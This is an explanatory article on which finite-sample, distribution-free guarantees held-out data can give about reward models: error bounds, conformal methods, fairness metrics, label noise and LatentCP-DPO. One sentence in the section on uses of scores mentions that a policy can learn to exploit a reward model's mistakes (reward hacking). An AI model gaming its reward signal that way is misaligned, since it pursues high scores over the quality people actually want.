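# Finite-sample statistical guarantees for reward models: what held-out data can certify

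## Reward models, held-out samples and types of guarantee

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a response to a prompt a numerical score, predicting how highly people would rate it. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive. A reward model learns from people's comparisons of a limited number of responses and can then score far more responses than anyone could read. Some of its scores will be wrong, so developers estimate how often by checking them against human judgements on a held-out sample, a set of cases not used in training. They can then use statistical theory to derive a provable guarantee about errors on cases that nobody has labelled. These guarantees take several forms, which differ greatly in strength.

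### Training on preference pairs

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from several language models. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred the second answer. Developers collect comparisons like this because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

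To build the reward model, developers typically start from an existing language model and attach a small linear layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number, as Lambert (2025) describes in a textbook that is also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Training needs a link between scores and choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952:

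P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the training pairs, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other one.

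The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, as Liu and colleagues point out, so a score of 3.1 has no meaning by itself. The 90% attached to a gap of 2.2 comes from a fitted formula, and the real rate could be quite different if people's choices do not follow Bradley–Terry or if the model has learned them badly. Guarantees from held-out data do not need the formula to be true, because they rest on a count of how often the ranking was right.

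### What the scores are for

One use of a reward model is to train a policy, the language model that produces the responses. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that its responses earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because a policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes (reward hacking). A second use is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes several responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. The third is grading, which uses the scores to select training examples, compare systems on a test, or flag outputs for a second look.

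Held-out accuracy can predict a reward model's usefulness better in one application than in another. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses on a range of tasks. The models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. When the researchers then trained policies with 17 reward models, the benchmark gave only a rough signal at the low end. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Some high-scoring reward models also helped little because they came from a different line of fine-tuned models than the policy. For example, a reward model built on Llama Instruct was a poor match for a policy from the Tulu series, although both descend from the same Llama base model.

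LLM judges now do much of this work. An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts to score or compare responses. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) studies the rating version, in which the judge scores each text on a fixed numerical scale. For the purpose of a guarantee, an LLM judge is a reward model like any other, because a bound on errors uses only the record of right and wrong verdicts. Benchmarks already treat judges this way. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) measures accuracy on preference pairs for prompted general models, models fine-tuned as judges, and reward models that output only a score. It shows the prompted and fine-tuned judges each pair twice, swapping the order of the responses, and averages the results, because judges can favour a position. The sample measures the judge with its particular prompt, response order and underlying model, so a developer who changes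 any of these has a new judge that the old results don't cover.

### Why held-out accuracy is an estimate

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for attaching uncertainty to reward scores, counts a tie as an error. If a reward model misranks 10% of all the pairs it will ever score, a random sample of 100 pairs will contain ten errors on average, but about 6% of such samples will contain five or fewer, and about 7% will contain fifteen or more. The developer might therefore report an accuracy of 95% or 85% for the same model, depending on the sample.

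Published benchmarks are larger than that overall, but their subsets are often not much larger. The Chat-Hard subset of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, has 456 pairs, according to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026). RewardBench 2's subset on following precise instructions has 160 prompts. The two highest scores that Malik and colleagues list for that subset are 66.3% and 61.9%, a difference of seven prompts.

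Evaluations that report a margin of error mostly calculate it using the central limit theorem, which says that the average of a large sample approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the resulting intervals on simulated evaluations with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. When a model answers every question correctly, the interval has zero width, even though the model's true accuracy is still uncertain. Bowyer et al. do not object to using the method for benchmarks with several thousand questions.

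A finite-sample guarantee holds without approximation at the developer's actual sample size n, whether that is 30 or 30,000. A distribution-free guarantee holds for any distribution of prompts, responses and labels. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, claim both properties for conformal prediction, a method that turns any model's scores into sets or intervals containing the true label at a chosen rate. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the model. A poor model or a tiny sample leads to very wide intervals, which are useless but still contain the true label at the chosen rate.

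### Exchangeability

Distribution-free guarantees still need an assumption that connects the labelled cases to the unlabelled ones. In this theory, that assumption is exchangeability. Cases Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁ are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The first n cases are the calibration set, the labelled examples that a developer keeps out of training and uses only to compute a bound, interval or threshold. The last is the next unlabelled case.

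A company might log 50,000 pairs in a month, shuffle them, and pay people to label the first 1,000. The labelled pairs and any later pair in the shuffled list are exchangeable, because every order was equally likely. They are not quite independent, because no pair can be drawn twice, but exchangeability does not require independence. Shafer and Vovk (2007) note in *A tutorial on conformal prediction* that independent draws from a single distribution are also exchangeable.

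Suppose the company labels 1,000 pairs in January and relies on them in March, after coding prompts have grown from 10% to 40% of traffic. If we draw one pair from each month, the chance that only the March pair is about coding is 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%, while the chance that only the January pair is about coding is 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. Exchangeability requires these probabilities to be equal, so a guarantee that assumes it does not apply to March, however many January pairs the company labels.

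### Five forms of guarantee

The reward model in the earlier example misranks about 10% of pairs. Its developer wants at most α = 5% of all pairs to end in a wrong automatic verdict, and uses a calibration set D of n preference pairs to choose a threshold for the gap between the two scores in a pair. If the gap exceeds the threshold, the model's ranking becomes the automatic verdict; otherwise a person decides. An error is an automatic verdict that disagrees with the human label.

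Let R(D) be the risk, meaning here the probability of an error on a new pair after the calibration set D has fixed the threshold. The threshold depends on which calibration set is drawn, so R(D) is random before the draw. Throughout, α is the highest risk the developer tolerates, and δ is the probability that an unlucky calibration set makes the statement false. J is the number of groups of interest, such as coding prompts or medical prompts, and Rⱼ(D) is the risk within group j.

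| Form | Statement | What is random |
|---|---|---|
| On average | E[R(D)] ≤ α | The calibration set and the next pair |
| High-probability | P(R(D) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ | The calibration set; R(D) already averages over new pairs |
| One group j | P(Rⱼ(D) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ | The calibration set; Rⱼ(D) averages over new pairs in group j |
| Simultaneous | P(Rⱼ(D) ≤ α for all j = 1, …, J) ≥ 1 − δ | The calibration set, which must serve all J groups at once |
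| Every input | P(error on x) ≤ α for every input x | The calibration set and the human label; the prompt and both responses stay fixed |

The guarantee on average is the weakest and is easily mistaken for a stronger one. Suppose half of all possible calibration sets lead to a threshold so high that no errors get through, and the other half lead to a threshold of zero, which gives an error rate of 10%. The average error rate is 5%, so a 5% guarantee holds, but a developer who draws from the second half has twice the intended error rate and no way of telling. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe the extreme case, where a share α of samples gives a rule that fails on every future case and the rest give a rule that never fails. They prove that some conformal methods that fit the model and set the interval on the same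 data can come close to this, but that split conformal prediction, which keeps a separate calibration set, cannot. They cite a result of Vovk's that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate of split conformal prediction exceeds α by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For n = 1,000 and δ = 5%, that is 3.9 percentage points.

A high-probability guarantee already includes such a margin, but it needs a stronger assumption. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the on-average form from exchangeability alone but require independent draws from one distribution for the high-probability form. The probability 1 − δ describes the procedure before the calibration set is drawn. Once the developer has a particular set, R(D) either is or is not below α, and the developer cannot tell which from the data. The same reading applies when there is no threshold to choose and the developer only wants to bound the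 error rate R of a fixed reward model. R is then an unknown constant, the upper bound U(D) is random, and the guarantee is P(R ≤ U(D)) ≥ 1 − δ.

Both forms of guarantee can hold even when a reward model performs badly on one kind of prompt. *RM-Bench*, a benchmark that tests whether reward models score substance above style, sorts its comparisons by difficulty. In the results that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranks 91.9% of easy pairs and 70.1% of hard pairs correctly, with an overall average of 82.6%. A group guarantee addresses this problem for groups that the developer names in advance. It does not carry over to groups that depend on the data or the system's own choices, as *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition* (2026) proves for systems that decide which measurements to collect.

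With J = 4 groups and δ = 5% for each group separately, the chance that at least one of the four statements is false can reach 20%. Using δ/J for each group restores the overall 5%, however the four statements depend on one another. *Certified Domain Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval* (2026) uses this correction for document search across several domains. The correction requires more labels. A group needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) cases, rounded up, even if none of them contains an error, according to a formula in *Conditional Validity for Adaptive Modality Acquisition*. For α = δ = 5%, that is 59 cases for a single group, and 86 for each of four groups when δ/4 replaces δ.

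Even the simultaneous form does not apply to individual inputs. Suppose that in every group the reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly with a wide gap between the scores, misranks 6% with a gap near zero, and misranks 4% with the same wide gap. Suppose also that the developer's procedure always puts the threshold between the narrow and wide gaps. The 6% then go to a person, but the 4% get an automatic verdict. R(D) and every Rⱼ(D) therefore equal 4% for any calibration set the developer could draw, so the first four statements in the table are true without using the allowance δ. Yet the automatic verdict is wrong every time on that 4% of inputs. Adding groups does not help if each new group contains the same mixture.

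*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) raises the same concern about language models, where a guarantee can hold on average despite needless caution on easy prompts and too many failures on hard ones. When inputs vary continuously, no distribution-free method can provide the fifth form of guarantee and remain informative. A developer who wants a guarantee therefore has to choose the quantity to certify and decide what counts as correct. The developer must then bound the fixed model's error, turn its scores into intervals or thresholds, and extend the result to groups. The last steps are to check that the sample matches the cases in use and to determine which guarantees still hold once someone optimises a policy against the model.

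## Choosing what to certify and what counts as correct

A guarantee from held-out data bounds the average of a loss, a number that measures how badly the reward model did on one case. A developer can bound that average from a random sample without further assumptions if they can compute the loss from the recorded labels and know its possible range in advance. Error rates meet both conditions. Researchers have also proposed guarantees for differences in mean score between groups and for the hidden reward behind people's choices, but these quantities don't meet both conditions.

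| Quantity | Can a random held-out sample bound it without further assumptions? |
|---|---|
| Pairwise error rate | Yes |
| Rate of approving harmful responses | Yes, if the sample has harm labels and enough harmful responses |
| Average error in an absolute rating | Yes, if ratings and predictions share a fixed scale |
| Difference in mean score between groups | No: scores have no fixed range, and their level can shift from prompt to prompt |
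| Hidden reward | No: nobody observes it, so the developer needs a model that links it to people's choices |

### Error rates and rating errors

The pairwise error rate uses a loss of 1 when the reward model ranks a pair wrongly and 0 otherwise, so misranking two similar jokes counts as much as misranking two responses to a request for instructions to make a poison. A developer can instead give safety mistakes a loss of 1 and style mistakes a loss of 0.1. Held-out data can still bound the average loss, as long as the developer fixes these weights before seeing the calibration set.

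A reward model can also act as a filter that approves any response scoring above a threshold. The "rate of approving harmful responses" can then mean two things. Suppose 200 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and the filter approves 10 of them along with 8,820 of the 9,800 harmless ones. It approves 5% of harmful responses, but only about 0.1% of the responses it approves are harmful. Held-out data can bound either rate. The first is harder to bound tightly because it depends only on harmful responses, and a random sample of 1,000 responses would contain only about 20 of them. If the developer adds harmful examples written by testers, the bound applies to harmful responses like those, which may differ from the ones the policy produces.

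If people rate responses from 1 to 5, and the developer limits the predictions to the same scale, the absolute error cannot exceed 4, so its average has a finite-sample bound. A reward model trained on preference pairs produces scores rather than ratings, so its developer must first fit a conversion from scores to ratings on data outside the calibration set. The bound then applies to the reward model and the conversion together.

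### Mean scores over different prompts

Someone auditing a reward model for fairness might want to certify that it gives the same average score to answers to economists' questions as to answers to physicists' questions. Preference pairs do not contain the information needed for this, because adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes none of the model's predictions about pairs, even if the amount differs from prompt to prompt.

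Adding 2 to every score that a reward model r gives on economics prompts produces a new model, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where c(x) is 2 for economics prompts and 0 for all others. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so c(x) cancels from the difference between their scores. The two models therefore fit the training data equally well and have the same held-out accuracy. But the mean score on economics prompts is 2 points higher under r′ than under r, and no number of preference pairs can show which is right.

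A simpler reward model does not remove the problem. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* considers a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response. It notes that pairs identify only the weights that affect score differences. The weight on a feature of the prompt alone, such as its subject, cancels like c(x). A trained network still gives each prompt some level, but that level is a by-product of the starting weights and the training procedure, and preference labels cannot be used to check it.

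Even an auditor who sets this aside and asks only for a confidence interval on the mean score, whatever the score represents, faces an obstacle because the score has no fixed range. *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proved that no useful distribution-free interval exists for the mean of an unbounded quantity. In the version of the result given in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000), if a method always gives a finite interval for even one distribution, there are other distributions for which its chance of containing the true mean is arbitrarily close to zero. This holds even among distributions whose mean, variance and all higher moments are finite.

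The reason is that very rare, very large scores can move a mean without appearing in the sample. Suppose a population of scores has a mean of 0, and one score in a million is replaced with 2,000,000, which raises the mean to about 2. A sample of 1,000 from the new population contains none of the huge scores 99.9% of the time, and then it looks like a sample from the old one. So if a method usually produces intervals that contain 0 and are shorter than 2 on samples from the old population, its intervals will usually miss the new mean. The course notes *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* prove the general theorem this way, by making the huge scores rarer and larger until the sample almost never contains one.

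This construction fails when the scores have a known range. If every score lies between 0 and 1, replacing one in a million moves the mean by at most a millionth. For this case, Romano and Wolf build an interval that is valid at every sample size and approaches the width of the usual bell-curve interval as the sample grows. An auditor can therefore clip the scores, setting everything above 5 to 5 and everything below −5 to −5, and certify the mean of the clipped scores, although clipping does not address c(x).

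Ranks can solve both problems if the auditor computes them within each prompt. For example, the auditor could sample ten other responses to the same prompt from the policy and record the share that the original response outscores. This share lies between 0 and 1, and adding c(x) to all eleven scores does not change it. Unlike a mean score, it depends on how good the other ten responses are. Ranking all responses across prompts would also bound the range, but the ranks would still depend on c(x).

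### Fairness definitions for reward models

In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) call a reward model group-fair if the mean scores of any two groups, each with its own distribution of prompts, differ by at most ε when the responses are equally good. They chose this definition because the usual test, which changes "he" to "she" in a prompt and compares the results, assumes that everyone asks the same questions. To get responses of similar quality, they used paper abstracts written by researchers, 2,000 from each of eight fields, with the fields standing for occupational groups. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract.

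For each of the eight reward models, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields had statistically significant differences in score. But each field has different prompts, so c(x) does not cancel, and two equally good abstracts can get different scores if their prompts have different levels. Most of the models ranked the fields similarly (five of the other seven had a correlation above 0.8 with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward), so the differences are unlikely to be accidents of individual training runs. They could still reflect something the models share, such as a higher level for familiar topics, rather than differences in answer quality between fields.

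Song and colleagues also report the largest gap between two fields' mean scores, divided by the model's overall mean score. This ratio depends on where the scale has its zero. Group means of 1.0 and 1.2 give a gap of 18%. Adding 10 to every score shrinks it to 1.8%, and subtracting 2 instead makes it −22%, but neither shift changes the model's preferences. The reported values run from −112% to 263%. The two models that rank highest on RewardBench have the smallest gaps by this measure, and Song and colleagues conclude that better reward models are also fairer. Their F-statistic, which compares differences between fields with the spread inside each field, does not depend on the zero point. Of the two top-ranked models, it also puts ArmoRM at the fair end, but it gives Nemotron-4-340B-Reward the second-largest disparity of the eight models.

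The lack of a fixed range matters less in this study. The significance tests have no finite-sample guarantee for unbounded scores, but with 2,000 abstracts per field, the normal approximation is probably accurate enough for differences this large.

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, define fairness in a way that avoids both obstacles. Their method, FARO, adds fairness constraints to reward model training. The simplest constraint, demographic parity, requires the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference, σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), to have nearly the same average in every group. This probability lies between 0 and 1, and it depends only on a difference between rewards for the same prompt, so c(x) cancels. Held-out pairs can therefore bound the gap between groups for a fixed reward model.

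Equal average probabilities do not imply equal error rates. Suppose a reward model assigns 70% to the recorded preference on every pair in group A. In group B, it assigns 80% on four-fifths of the pairs and 30% on the rest. Both averages are 70%, so demographic parity holds. But the model ranks every pair in group A correctly and gets 20% of group B wrong. Choi and colleagues state that their probability-based constraint bounds the disparity in actual rankings from above, but in this example the constraint gives a gap of zero while the rankings differ by 20 percentage points.

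FARO also comes with a certificate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the unfairness of the trained model in the whole population is at most

ρ + Õ(R/√T) + O(√(ln(1/δ)/n_min)),

where ρ is the error allowed in each round of training, T is the number of rounds, R limits the weight on the constraints, and n_min is the size of the smallest group. The O and Õ symbols stand for constants (and, for Õ, logarithmic factors) that the theorem does not specify, so a developer with 500 pairs in the smallest group cannot turn the expression into a percentage.

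The proof also has two gaps. First, the last term would be right for a model fixed before seeing the data, but FARO trains on the same pairs that enter the bound. A flexible model can satisfy the constraint on those pairs and violate it elsewhere, so a valid bound needs a term for that flexibility. Second, the proof averages the parameters from all rounds and assumes convexity, meaning that the averaged model is no less fair than the individual models are on average. Neural networks are generally not convex in their parameters.

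FARO can still reduce bias in practice. In a test on questions designed to expose stereotypes, demographic-parity training reduced the bias score of the small language model Gemma-2-2b-it from 14.7 to 6.8 on ambiguous questions, while accuracy stayed almost the same. A developer who wants a certificate can train with FARO, freeze the trained model and use fresh pairs to bound the gap.

### Recorded labels and right answers

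Even a valid bound on the pairwise error rate counts disagreements with recorded labels, and those labels can be wrong. Suppose a reward model picks the better response 95% of the time, and annotators record the opposite of the right answer on 20% of pairs, independently of whether the model is right. The model agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77%.

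A model with a true error rate of 5% therefore has a measured error rate of 23% on the held-out data. A perfect model would have a measured rate of 20%, so no developer could certify α = 5% for it on all pairs, however large the calibration set.

If e is the true error rate, f is the share of flipped labels, and the flips are independent of the model's mistakes, the recorded error rate is f + e(1 − 2f). A developer who knows f can solve for e. With a recorded error rate of 23% and a flip rate of 20%, e is (0.23 − 0.20)/0.60 = 5%, but if the flip rate is really 18%, e is 7.8%. Independence is doubtful when the model learned from the same annotators. If the model and the annotators both favour long answers, they will often be wrong together, and the recorded error rate will make the model look too good. Without independence, a recorded error rate of 23% and a flip rate of 20% are compatible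 with any true error rate from 3% to 43%.

Annotators often disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which describes how the language model InstructGPT was trained, reports that labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. If every pair had one right answer and labellers made independent mistakes, this would imply that each was wrong about 16% of the time. Shared mistakes would raise agreement, so the real error rate could be higher.

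Annotators can disagree without any of them making an error. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference labels as subjective and variable between annotators. If 70% of people prefer a short answer and 30% prefer a long one, a label from someone in the minority still accurately records that person's view. The developer therefore has to decide what the reward model should predict. If the target is the choice of a randomly selected person, single labels from random people are correct by definition, and even the best model will have a 30% error rate on such pairs. If the target is the majority view or an expert's judgement, the calibration set needs labels that measure it, for example from several annotators per pair.

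### From observed preferences to hidden rewards

A more ambitious aim is to certify the hidden reward itself, the quantity that r(x, y) estimates. No dataset records it, so nobody can compare estimates with true values. Zheng, Zhou and Zhu (2026) study this problem in general in *Beyond Prediction*. One of their examples is wildfire risk, where records contain the weather and the number of fires but not the underlying risk. They note that a valid uncertainty set for such a quantity is impossible without additional structure. Their method, LatentCP, requires a known formula for how the hidden quantity produces the observed data, but does not require knowing how the hidden quantity varies across cases.

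*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to preferences, with Bradley–Terry as the known formula. DPO stands for Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats a scaled log-ratio between the new policy's and the original policy's probabilities as the reward.

The method first trains a pilot policy on some of the labelled pairs and uses the rest as a calibration set. For a new pair, conformal prediction then gives a set of plausible preferences, which may contain "first response", "second response", both or neither. With probability at least 1 − γ, on average over calibration sets and new pairs, this set contains the preference a person would record. So far the method assumes only exchangeability.

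The next step converts the set of preferences into a set of possible gaps between the two responses' hidden rewards. The developer chooses a failure rate α larger than γ and keeps every gap for which the Bradley–Terry model gives the preferences in the set a total probability of at least 1 − γ/α. With α = 10% and γ = 2%, this threshold is 80%. If the set contains only "first response", the method then keeps every gap of at least ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in favour of that response. If the set contains both preferences, every gap meets the threshold and the developer learns nothing. The method also keeps every gap if the set is empty. In a test of a small language model on HelpSteer2, a dataset of human preferences, the target coverage was 90% and the average set contained 1.66 preferences, so the sets for at least 66% of pairs contained both.

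If Bradley–Terry is correct, the method keeps the true gap at least a fraction 1 − α of the time. The set misses the recorded preference at most a fraction γ of the time, so the probability that Bradley–Terry assigns, at the true gap, to preferences outside the set averages at most γ. The method discards the true gap only when this probability exceeds γ/α. By Markov's inequality, that happens at most a fraction α of the time.

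If Bradley–Terry is wrong, the bound gets worse. Let Δ be the average distance between the real preference probabilities and those that Bradley–Terry gives at the true rewards. For pairs, the distance is the difference in the probability that a person prefers the first response. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of missing the true reward gap is at most

α(1 + Δ/γ),

or 100% if that is smaller. With α = 10%, γ = 2% and Δ = 2 percentage points, the bound is 20%, twice the intended rate.

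Label noise alone can make the bound useless. Suppose the true rewards imply that people prefer the better response 95% of the time, and noise flips 20% of the labels. The recorded rate is then 77%, so Δ is 18 points and the bound is 10% × (1 + 18/2) = 100%. The developer cannot detect this from separate pairs, because Bradley–Terry can reproduce any probability between 0 and 1 with some reward gap, so the recorded 77% looks the same as a correct model with a smaller gap.

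Actual coverage can be far better than the bound. Liu and colleagues assigned known rewards to responses, generated rankings of six responses each, and swapped two neighbouring responses in 10% of the rankings. With α = 30%, the sets contained the true rewards 98.0% of the time with the swaps and 97.5% without them. These swaps were mild departures from the assumed model, so the test gives little evidence about strong or systematic ones.

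The method then trains a final policy on pairs without labels, maximising its performance under the least favourable reward gap in each set. When Liu and colleagues flipped 20% of the HelpSteer2 labels, ordinary DPO's accuracy on clean test labels fell from 57.1% to 54.1% between the fourth and eighth passes over the data, while LatentCP-DPO stayed near 57.4%. This result supports LatentCP-DPO as a training method but does not test its guarantee about hidden rewards.

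The caution also creates a bias that more data do not remove. With α = 10% and γ = 2%, the training objective for a single pair is highest when the policy's implied preference probability is 80% for a set with one preference, and 50% for a set with both or neither. These targets are the same whether the true probability is 65% or 99%, and additional unlabelled pairs only help the policy reach them more precisely. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed α and γ with γ below α/2, there is a problem with one prompt and two responses in which the trained policy falls short of the best one by at least a fixed amount, however many labelled and unlabelled examples there are.

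In a simulation with pairwise preferences, the average shortfall dropped from 5.66 × 10⁻⁴ with 128 unlabelled pairs to 2.73 × 10⁻⁵ with about a million, close to a floor of 2.66 × 10⁻⁵. The remaining bias was small in that case. Lowering γ while keeping α fixed moves the 80% target towards 100%. It also tends to produce more sets that contain both preferences, and the target for those sets is 50%.

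## Bounding the error rate of a fixed reward model

The pairwise error rate is the easiest quantity to certify. The developer freezes the reward model, the rule for ties and the labelling process, then draws n new pairs independently from the source of interest. Several pairs built from one prompt would not be independent. The reward model errs on each independently drawn pair with the same unknown probability R, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The developer then uses this number to compute an upper bound U that falls below R for at most a share δ of samples.

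### An exact bound from the error count

The Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934, comes from testing every possible error rate against the data. If the true rate were p, the probability of seeing k or fewer errors in n pairs would be

F(k; n, p) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i pairs from n. This probability falls as p rises. When it is below δ, k errors are implausibly few for a rate of p, and the developer rejects that rate. The bound U is the value of p at which F(k; n, p) equals δ.

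Let R be the true error rate and k* the largest count for which F(k*; n, R) is below δ. U falls below R only when the sample contains k* or fewer errors, which happens with probability F(k*; n, R) < δ.

With no errors, F is (1 − p)ⁿ, so U = 1 − δ^(1/n). For δ = 5%, 29 pairs without an error are enough to certify an error rate of at most 10%, and 299 are enough for 1%. If the sample contains one error, the developer needs 46 and 473 pairs for the same bounds. For larger counts, U is the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, which most statistical software can compute. With 100 errors in 1,000 pairs, U is 11.7%. Software often returns a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate at each end. Its upper end is 12.0%, which is valid but looser than necessary for a one-sided claim.

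No better bound exists for this problem, at least among bounds that never decrease as the error count grows. Suppose another method gave an upper bound of 11% for 100 errors in 1,000 pairs. If the true error rate were 11.5%, more than 5% of samples would contain 100 or fewer errors, and the method's bound would be too low in all of them.

A developer can calculate the chance of passing before collecting any labels. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that U is at most α exactly when F(k; n, α) is at most δ. This gives the largest number of errors that still passes, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of making no more errors than that at an assumed true error rate. If the true error rate is 5% and the target is 10%, a sample of 179 pairs passes with up to 11 errors, which happens about 80% of the time. If the true rate is 9%, the same chance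 of passing requires more than 5,000 pairs. The number of pairs needed therefore depends mostly on how far the model's true error rate is below the target.

### Bounds for graded losses

Clopper–Pearson applies only when each case is scored as right or wrong. Ratings and weighted mistakes produce graded losses, which need other bounds. The bounds below require losses between 0 and 1, so a developer would divide an absolute error on a 1-to-5 rating scale by 4. Let L be the average loss in the sample and R the true average loss.

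Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest bound:

R ≤ L + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The margin is the same expression as in Vovk's result for split conformal prediction, so for 1,000 pairs and δ = 5% it is again 3.9 percentage points. It doesn't depend on how many errors the model makes, so the sample size can be chosen in advance. At the same δ, a margin of 2 points takes 3,745 pairs. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, explains that the bound also holds for pairs drawn without replacement from a finite log. R is then the average over that log.

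The fixed margin is wasteful when errors are rare. Seldin's textbook also gives the kl bound, which is the largest R that satisfies

L ln(L/R) + (1 − L) ln((1 − L)/(1 − R)) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

The left-hand side measures how different two coins are when their probabilities of heads are the error rates L and R. The kl bound is never looser than Hoeffding's. With no errors in 299 pairs, the kl and Clopper–Pearson upper bounds on the error rate are both 1.0%, while Hoeffding's is 7.1%.

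Neither bound uses the variance of the losses. The empirical Bernstein bound does. In the version that Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove, V is the sample variance and

R ≤ L + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

The middle term is small when the losses are all similar. The last term does not depend on the variance and dominates in small samples. For right-or-wrong verdicts with δ = 5%, empirical Bernstein gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding on 1,000 pairs only if the model misranks fewer than about 14% of them. On 100 pairs, it is tighter only if the model misranks at most one.

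Betting bounds adapt to the data differently. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that the true average loss is at least m. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each observed loss Z multiplies it by 1 + λ(m − Z), where the stake λ may depend on earlier losses but not on the current one. If the claim is true, the gambler cannot expect to gain, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For δ = 5%, the developer can therefore reject the claim once the wealth reaches 20.

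For example, a developer who expects an error rate of about 10% might try to rule out 12.5%. With λ = 0.229, each correct verdict multiplies the wealth by 1.029 and each error multiplies it by 0.8. The bet is fair if the true rate is 12.5%, because the average factor is then 0.875 × 1.029 + 0.125 × 0.8 = 1. After 900 correct verdicts and 100 errors, the wealth is 20.9, so the developer can rule out 12.5%. A developer who expected a rate of 5% and chose the stake to match would have lost nearly all the wealth on the same data. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas avoid guessing the rate by using strategies that learn the stake from earlier observations, though the resulting intervals are somewhat wider. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's intervals are special cases of the betting method, according to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023).

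The table compares 95% upper bounds from two samples of 1,000. In the second, the rating errors are 0.2 points on half the responses and 0.6 points on the other half, averaging 0.40.

| Method | 100 errors in 1,000 pairs | Rating errors averaging 0.40 points |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 11.7% | Does not apply |
| kl | 12.5% | 0.50 |
| Betting, with a constant stake chosen in advance | 12.5% | 0.42 |
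| Empirical Bernstein | 13.4% | 0.45 |
| Hoeffding | 13.9% | 0.55 |
| Normal approximation (no finite-sample guarantee) | 11.6% | 0.41 |

The betting row uses the stakes from the example above for the error count and λ = 1 for the ratings. Clopper–Pearson is the natural choice for error counts. For graded losses with low variance, betting does best, followed by empirical Bernstein. In simulations by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, betting likewise roughly matched the alternatives on fair coin tosses and gave much narrower intervals on low-variance, asymmetric data.

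*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compares how often three of these bounds certify a rule for accepting real language model outputs, including extracted names and answers to factual questions. Of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, Hoeffding certified 51 at strict targets, empirical Bernstein 72 and betting 80. At looser targets, Hoeffding sometimes succeeded where empirical Bernstein failed, because the losses in those samples varied too much for the variance term to help. Most combinations failed under every bound, mainly because the models' error rates were far above the targets, which a tighter bound cannot fix.

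### Normal approximations on small samples

The normal approximation gives the lowest bound in the first column of the table. With 1,000 pairs and 100 errors, it differs from Clopper–Pearson by only 0.1 percentage points, so the choice between them matters little. With fewer pairs or rarer errors, the approximation can be badly wrong.

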